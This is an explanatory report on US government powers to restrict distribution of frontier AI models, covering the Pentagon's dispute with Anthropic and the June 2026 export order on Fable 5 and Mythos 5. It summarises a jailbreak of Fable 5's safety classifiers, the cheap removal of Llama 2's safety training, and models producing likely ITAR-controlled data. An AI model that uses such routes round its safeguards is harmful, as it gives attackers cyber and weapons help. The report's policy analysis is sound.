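# Government powers to restrict the distribution of frontier AI models, and conflicts with developers over their use

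## How frontier models are distributed, and the kinds of power a government has over them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train these models have mostly decided for themselves who may use them and for what. In 2026 the United States government began to contest both decisions, and two disputes with one developer, Anthropic, have tested how far the government's legal powers go. First, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Then, in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

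How much any such power can achieve depends on something quite physical, namely who holds a copy of the model.

### Who holds the weights

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download.

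With API access, customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider keeps control after release. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the provider can monitor how people use the model, tighten the safety filters, cut off one customer or shut down the whole service. A shutdown can happen very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. It began restoring them at the end of the month. But a provider can't always limit a shutdown to the people an order covers. The June order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not check each user's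 nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

A developer can also place a model on a customer's own systems or those of its contractor, as Anthropic does with the Claude models the Pentagon uses. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running there. The company also cannot see what the military types into it. The deployed model does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it. Anthropic's limits on use are therefore contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. If the customer breaks them, the developer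 can do little more than invoke the contract or withhold the next version.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Nobody can undo its release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still get copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Safeguards are also easy to remove once someone has the file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which a research team removed the safety training from a large model in Meta's Llama 2 family for less than $200 of computing. A government that wants to keep such a model from particular users has to act before publication, because afterwards it can only make copies harder to find or use.

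Finally, a developer may keep a model for internal use. A government then has no outside customers to cut off, but it can still restrict staff access, as the June order did by expressly covering Anthropic's own foreign employees. An internal model could also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but judged that current security might not hold against the most capable attackers.

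### Why 2026: the Mythos announcement

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open model weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act later, according to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

The discussion changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company reported that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of launching the model publicly, Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give access to a group of large technology and finance companies, including Apple,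 Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic made the technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Two other findings are more directly relevant to policy. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came from better coding and reasoning, so other developers pursuing the same general improvements could expect their models to gain it too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security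 training could also ask the model for an attack in the evening and have a complete one by morning. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run but warned of a difficult transition.

Outside evidence matters because a company has an interest in making its product sound formidable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active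 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

Epoch AI, a research group, set out another of the sceptics' objections in a review of the public evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it is less reassuring to a government, because it means at least two companies had reached roughly this level.

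RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank, traces the practice of holding back models to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In 2026, though, the restricted ability was one that states themselves use and fear. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several US agencies before any outside organisation received Mythos Preview, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Private companies were now choosing who got early access to a tool of national-security value and setting the terms, and they still make many of these decisions. In October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply to the company for the tier that suits their work.

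The US government first responded formally with an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary government preview of certain advanced models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the administration's stated aim is to keep the US lead in AI while dealing with the risk to computer networks and critical infrastructure. RUSI accepts that some of this attention is warranted, but objects that a few officials and companies decide on access using criteria that outsiders cannot see.

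### Four kinds of power

Governments regulate the distribution of frontier models to everybody else, and they are also customers for those models. Each role gives them different powers, and the main practical difference is whether a private customer can lose access.

| Power | What the government does | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Barring distribution | Forbids supply to some or all users, or requires a licence for it | Private and government customers alike |
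| Review before release | Examines a model before the developer offers it to the public | Private customers indirectly, through delay or changes to the model |
| Refusing to buy | Excludes a developer from government systems | Government buyers, and contractors in what they supply for those systems |
| Compelling supply | Orders a developer to serve the government, or to serve it first | The developer; private customers feel it only if capacity runs short |

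Of the US government's powers to bar distribution, export control is the one that has stopped a frontier model. According to HSF Kramer, the government first used it to restrict foreign access to such a model in June 2026. Export control formally applies to foreigners, but it becomes a general ban when a developer cannot tell them apart from its other users.

Review alone does not block a release. The June executive order allows for up to 30 days of examination and expressly creates no licensing requirement. But a developer may not feel free to decline when the same government can impose export controls days after a launch, and HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really "voluntary". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework, which also makes its details hard to judge. By contrast, the European Union's AI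 Office can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model under published articles of the AI Act.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon, like any customer, is free to choose its AI vendor. The legal dispute is over measures that go further. A procurement statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary of defence exclude a supplier from national security systems as a "supply chain risk". The exclusion can also cover the supplier's product when it is part of equipment that a contractor sells for those systems. The court held that it does not extend to the contractor's other business, so a firm that builds radar for the military could still use an excluded model in its payroll department. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a much wider ban, on any commercial activity between military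 contractors and Anthropic. Had the ban stood, the government could have used its power over its own purchases to restrict private ones.

A government can also compel a developer to supply it with a model. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national-defence orders first, and in February Hegseth raised the possibility of using it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits. Such an order would not need to restrict anyone else's access to the model.

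### The legal terms

An American agency has only the powers that Congress has delegated to it by statute, not a general authority to stop things it considers dangerous. Federal law forbids it to issue orders "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The delegation usually comes with conditions. Before using section 3252, for instance, the secretary must consult relevant officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. A company can therefore challenge an order by arguing that the statute does not cover the case or that an official skipped a required step.

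Agencies use delegated powers either through general rules or through orders to particular parties. In ordinary rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft, takes written comments from anyone, and explains its final choice in light of them. This is slow, but it gives companies warning and courts a record to review. An interim final rule is faster because it takes effect before the agency collects comments. The Commerce Department's export-control office issued one on 15 November 2026 covering remote use of advanced chips and servers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That rule applies across the industry, whereas the June order was a letter to one company.

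Companies may normally do whatever the law does not forbid, but a licence requirement bars them from distributing a model until an agency approves. The agency can also limit its approval to named customers or attach conditions. This makes licensing far more flexible than a flat ban and gives officials considerable bargaining power.

When a company sues, the judge will often ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". This test concerns the agency's reasoning, so a judge must uphold a properly reasoned decision even if they would have decided differently. A decision fails the test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence. Judges also look for pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one. They defer more to the government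 on national security, but within limits.

If the company wins, or looks likely to, the court has several remedies. A *stay* suspends an order or a judgment while the litigation continues. An *injunction* orders officials to do something or not to do it; a preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and a permanent one follows the decision. *Vacatur* cancels the agency's action but does not in itself stop the agency from trying again. A court can also send a flawed decision back to the agency to fix and leave it in force in the meantime. Judges have done this where cancelling the decision might have caused blackouts.

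The Pentagon case shows how a government can use these powers together. On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California found for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that the company needed both vacatur, which cancels the Pentagon's designation, and a permanent injunction. Vacatur alone would not have stopped other agencies from again following a presidential instruction to drop Anthropic's products. The judge refused the government's request for a seven-day stay of the injunction.

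Temporary remedies are unusually important for frontier models because a developer that has to wait for a final ruling may win the right to distribute a model it has already replaced. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and was offering Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by October. The June export order lasted 18 days. The California court took six months to reach judgment, and a preliminary injunction blocked the Pentagon's measures in that case for more than five of those months.

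## Export controls: when giving access to a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the president to regulate exports of goods, software and technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These controls are easy to apply to machine parts or blueprints, because the foreign buyer receives the item itself. But a foreign customer can get most of the benefit of an AI model without receiving any part of it, and lawyers disagree about whether this counts as an export.

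Whether a company needs a licence depends on whether the item is subject to the EAR, whether a control applies to it, and whether the company is exporting or releasing it. Even if all three are true, an exclusion may take the item outside the regulations altogether.

### Items, exports and releases

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is, is subject to the EAR by default. Most ordinary goods are subject to the EAR but leave the country without a licence.

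An item can be a physical product, software or "technology". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that ECRA defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The definition is awkward for an AI model because someone has to identify the item that the model is necessary for, and the law firm points out that Commerce's June letter to Anthropic did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

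An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad counts. "Releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. This rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The regulations treat the disclosure as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

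A release happens through "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that "reveals" technology or source code, or through "oral or written exchanges" of either. Much of the argument about AI models is over what "reveals" means.

The exclusions include published material and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The exclusion for published material matters most for open-weight models.

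### Ways of controlling an item

BIS normally controls items by placing them on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the exporter uses to look up the destinations that require a licence. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and usually needs a licence only for embargoed countries or for prohibited users and uses.

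BIS can use a temporary category, 0Y521, to control an item before deciding how to classify it. The Y stands for a letter showing the type of item. Mayer Brown suggests using this category for frontier models. BIS would publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer would know the threshold. Separately, 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

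An is-informed letter is quicker than a new list entry. In the letter, BIS confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that BIS used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it used them for AI models. The power to send them comes from specific provisions on dangerous uses and users. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, for instance, allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

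If officials learn that a model will help anyone write cyberattacks, they can't wait months for a rulemaking, and attackers might learn from a public notice where to look. But when BIS acts privately, other developers can't tell what standard it applied or whether they will be next.

BIS can use a letter to require a licence for exports of an item that is subject to the EAR, but it cannot use one to turn something else into an export. If API access is not an export or a release, the customer won't need a licence for it even if BIS sends a letter.

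### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through an interim final rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It did not cover open-weight models. A companion provision extended the control to weights that a company trained abroad on controlled US chips, including versions fine-tuned afterwards.

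The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a main compliance date of 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it then. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* nonetheless dates the rescission to that month, while Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* shows how the confusion spread, because its title reports a rescission but its text describes an instruction to officials not to enforce the rule.

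Commerce itself had been unclear about whether it had rescinded the rule. It "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF version, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process. They concluded on 12 May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule of the kind agencies must submit to Congress.

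An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, though some provisions on chips survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on weights was law for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it. It was still law when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, but it would have been of little use against API customers, who never receive the weights. As of early December 2026, no entry on the control list names model weights.

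### The dispute over API access

For years BIS held that using a computer or a program remotely was not an export. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Similarly, a company could run a program on a US server and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions along these lines, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them widely, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

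An API customer closely resembles a user of hosted software and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release because it reveals nothing. On this reading, it is "a considerable stretch" to call every exchange with a model a release of the model.

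Commerce would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. That person can thereby copy some of the model's abilities without ever seeing its weights. If enough answers together amount to the technology, access to the model arguably reveals it. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill in October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on the problem.

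Harvard Law Review responds by pointing to object code, which BIS expressly excludes from its definition of a deemed export even though an engineer can, slowly and with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make API access one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering. But even if distillation does count as a release, it takes many queries from a determined customer. That risk is a reason to restrict bulk use, but it doesn't justify treating a single query from a user abroad as an export.

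The government might also try to apply a provision on software keys to the API keys that customers use to access a model. Under section 734.19 of the EAR, a key that lets someone use a piece of software has the same classification as the software, so exporting the key needs a licence whenever exporting the software would. However, the provision does not mention API keys, and it would control a key only if the model were already controlled.

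Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would bar foreign entities from accessing controlled items through a cloud network or similar system without a BIS licence (Bloomberg Government, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls*, 2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). In August it was still in the Senate Banking Committee (PolicySoup bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*).

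Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That's a fair inference, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubts about a power an agency already has, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to place a model under export controls before it could require a licence for remote access to it.

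Rozenshtein, writing the day before the text of the June letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The wording of the regulations better supports the sceptics. An agency may change its interpretation, but a confidential letter to one company is an odd way to abandon a position that a whole industry has relied on since 2009.

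### Outputs as controlled technology

Under another theory, the export is the model's answers, which reach the user whether or not the model itself does. An answer may be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein raises this possibility for outputs that would help with cyberattacks, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly supports it.

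The same reasoning applies to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the State Department controls technical data about weapons and other defence articles. Both sets of rules define controlled information by what it can be used for, so a schematic for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it.

Just Security reports some evidence that models can already produce such material. The Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence articles. It used plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as ITAR-controlled. The institute did not build anything to check that the information was accurate, so the tests show that the problem exists but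 not how large it is.

If a model's answer to a foreign user is an export, the user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model, since that company decides who gets access and with what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

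The exclusion for published material does not solve the developer's problem either. Although much of what a model writes repeats public sources, it can also combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer to one person is not a publication. ITAR's equivalent exclusion is even narrower because it depends on listed channels such as bookshops and public libraries.

Taken literally, the theory would require a developer to classify every answer while the model is writing it, and to know the reader's nationality and location. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and users can lie about where they are. A developer could instead block whole fields such as aerospace and advanced manufacturing, but that would ruin the product for legitimate users, while Chinese competitors face no comparable restriction. Just Security found that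 neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance, and recommended that both agencies focus on the most sensitive areas and not expect perfect compliance.

The outputs theory gives the government a reasonable basis for acting against particular dangerous answers, but a much weaker one for cutting off a whole model. Harvard Law Review notes that the June letter named Anthropic's models but no specific outputs, and that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential outputs. A ban on all foreign access would have to be a precaution. Rozenshtein observes that the government would need to show that the developer's filters fail to stop the dangerous answers, which is a factual question that definitions can't settle.

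### The November 2026 rule on chips

The interim final rule that removed the control on weights also deals with remote access, but to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced US chips were able to rent them in other countries' data centres, and the 2009 advisory opinion meant that BIS's rules did not stop this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export such chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. (The rule speaks of "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

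"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. This is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that were already selling that much to the companies concerned have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. The rule is already in force, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

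BIS did this by attaching the condition to the chip, which is physically shipped abroad, without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. The condition applies again if the data centre later takes on different customers. Wiley's alert accordingly describes the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. BIS can't easily do the same for a model that stays on a server in the United States, because the developer has shipped nothing to which BIS could attach a condition.

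### One model, distributed four ways

Suppose that in early December 2026 a US company has a new closed model and has not received a letter about it from BIS.

The company first copies the weights to a partner's servers in Toronto. This is an export whether the weights are classed as software or technology. The company probably needs no licence, since no list entry names model weights and Canada is not under embargo, but an is-informed letter could impose a licence requirement immediately. If the company sends the file with end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards, and gives nobody else the means to decrypt it, the regulations do not count the transfer as an export. The company could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Toronto, but its partner could not run the model from that copy without the key.

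Next, a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens the same file in the company's San Francisco office. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, access to weights is probably a release of technology, which would make this a deemed export to Canada. This is open to argument, because a screen full of numbers reveals little to the person looking at it, and a lawyer could compare weights to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. If the engineer were a permanent resident of the United States, opening the file would not be an export, because permanent residents are not foreign persons. If the engineer was born in Iran and later became Canadian, the EAR would consider only Canada, whereas ITAR counts every country of which a person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

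AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a licence requirement for model weights could shut those researchers out of their own work. Just Security suggests technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company screens its staff, logs their use of internal models and lets them see only what they have been cleared for.

A customer in Toronto then sends the model a question through the API, while the weights stay where they are. Under BIS's advisory opinions, the company has not exported the model. Under the reading behind the June letter, it has, and a letter naming the model would require the company to get a licence to serve this customer. If the outputs theory is right, the need for a licence depends on what the model replies. A marketing email is not controlled, but a detailed design for a radar component may be, although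 sending even that to a Canadian in Canada may not require a licence.

Finally, the company posts the weights on a public website, where the customer in Toronto and everyone else can download a permanent copy. Export control is weakest here because published material is not subject to the EAR, so an is-informed letter cannot impose a licence requirement on it. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, unclassified software or technology is published once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Weights on a site that made users promise not to pass them on would not meet that definition. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as a plausible defence for Anthropic's API models too, but that seems optimistic, since the public has been able to use those models but has never had their weights.

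The exclusion protects only what is already public, so BIS could still send a letter while the file was only on the company's servers. But if BIS treated posting the file as the forbidden export, it would invite a free-speech challenge. BIS could also rewrite the exclusion, as it has done before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the EAR, and so are files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun, even when anyone can download them.

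## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce's 12 June 2026 order to Anthropic depended on the broad reading of export law, under which using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce lifted the order before any court ruled on that reading, and none has since, as of early December 2026.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had put on any model.

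The most relevant safeguards here are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the model from answering requests that look like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past the classifiers would mostly reach this harmless material, which the company calls the "safety margin".

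In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

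Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, writes that a US company then took its concerns to senior officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, according to Rozenshtein's summary of his account.

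Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which arrived late that Friday afternoon. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, including deemed exports, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign companies as well as individuals. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

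The letter imposed a licence requirement, but in practice it worked as a ban. Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreign customers, but it had hundreds of millions of users and only an hour and a half to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available. HSF Kramer notes that while the restrictions lasted, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it does, it may be able to comply with a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

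### How the restrictions ended

While Anthropic negotiated, its technical staff met officials almost every day, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald that cited a person close to the company. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to organisations listed in an annex. It described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

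According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. This removed a side effect of the first letter. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the models could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model. Commerce could vet a short list of organisations for Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on the classifiers.

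Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Access to Mythos 5 widened more slowly, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, would get the model.

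As part of the settlement, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often, a drawback Anthropic acknowledged.

Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published four commitments. When a new model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will help with the testing. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes. It will also set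 aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with competitors on a voluntary security standard. Some of this work was new, and some was already under way. Lutnick described the result more loosely, writing on X of two weeks spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, and the licence requirement no longer applies. If the company broke a commitment, the government's most obvious response would be to send another letter.

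### The dispute over the facts

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous this was and whether Anthropic responded responsibly.

Sacks said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration turned to export controls reluctantly because Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown also describe a serious flaw that opened up the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks. If that is right, Anthropic had in effect put Mythos 5 on sale to the public, and it's easy to see why officials would not wait.

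Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the order. It said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities found this way were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled models for this kind of finding, no developer could launch a new one.

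By 30 June, Anthropic had tested other models and found that three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

These tests are the best public evidence on the question. If much weaker models can do the same things, taking Fable 5 offline denies an attacker very little. But the tests cover only what the Amazon report demonstrated. On 12 June officials could not be sure that the technique would fail on harder targets, and it was not unreasonable to want the model offline while someone found out. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and its account became less favourable over time, since its first statement mentioned the discovery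 of vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, though it is Anthropic's account of the centre's opinion.

The alleged refusal is harder to assess. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model in either of its two statements. The company produced a fix within 18 days, which suggests it could have agreed to one at the start. However, it may have been willing to work on a fix but not to withdraw the model in the meantime. It may also have thought the behaviour too harmless to justify blocking more legitimate work.

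The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last, because asking a model to fix some code is not an obscure technique.

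The order looks more like a result of general alarm about cyberattacks than a campaign against Anthropic. Officials negotiated daily and lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, and in the same month they reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the initial launch of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. Some people suspected, however, that the real motive was to punish Anthropic, the only company to receive an order. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, already in a legal fight with the company, celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

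### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and on section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Neither provision supports the order unless letting someone use a model counts as an export or a release, which is doubtful. Even if it does, each provision would still have to justify an order covering every foreign person in the world.

The ECRA section, on interim controls for emerging technologies, fits a worldwide order better because the power depends on the technology's importance to national security, not on who uses it. A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software could plausibly qualify. One of the section's examples of an interim control is telling a person that they need a licence, so Commerce had some basis for acting by letter.

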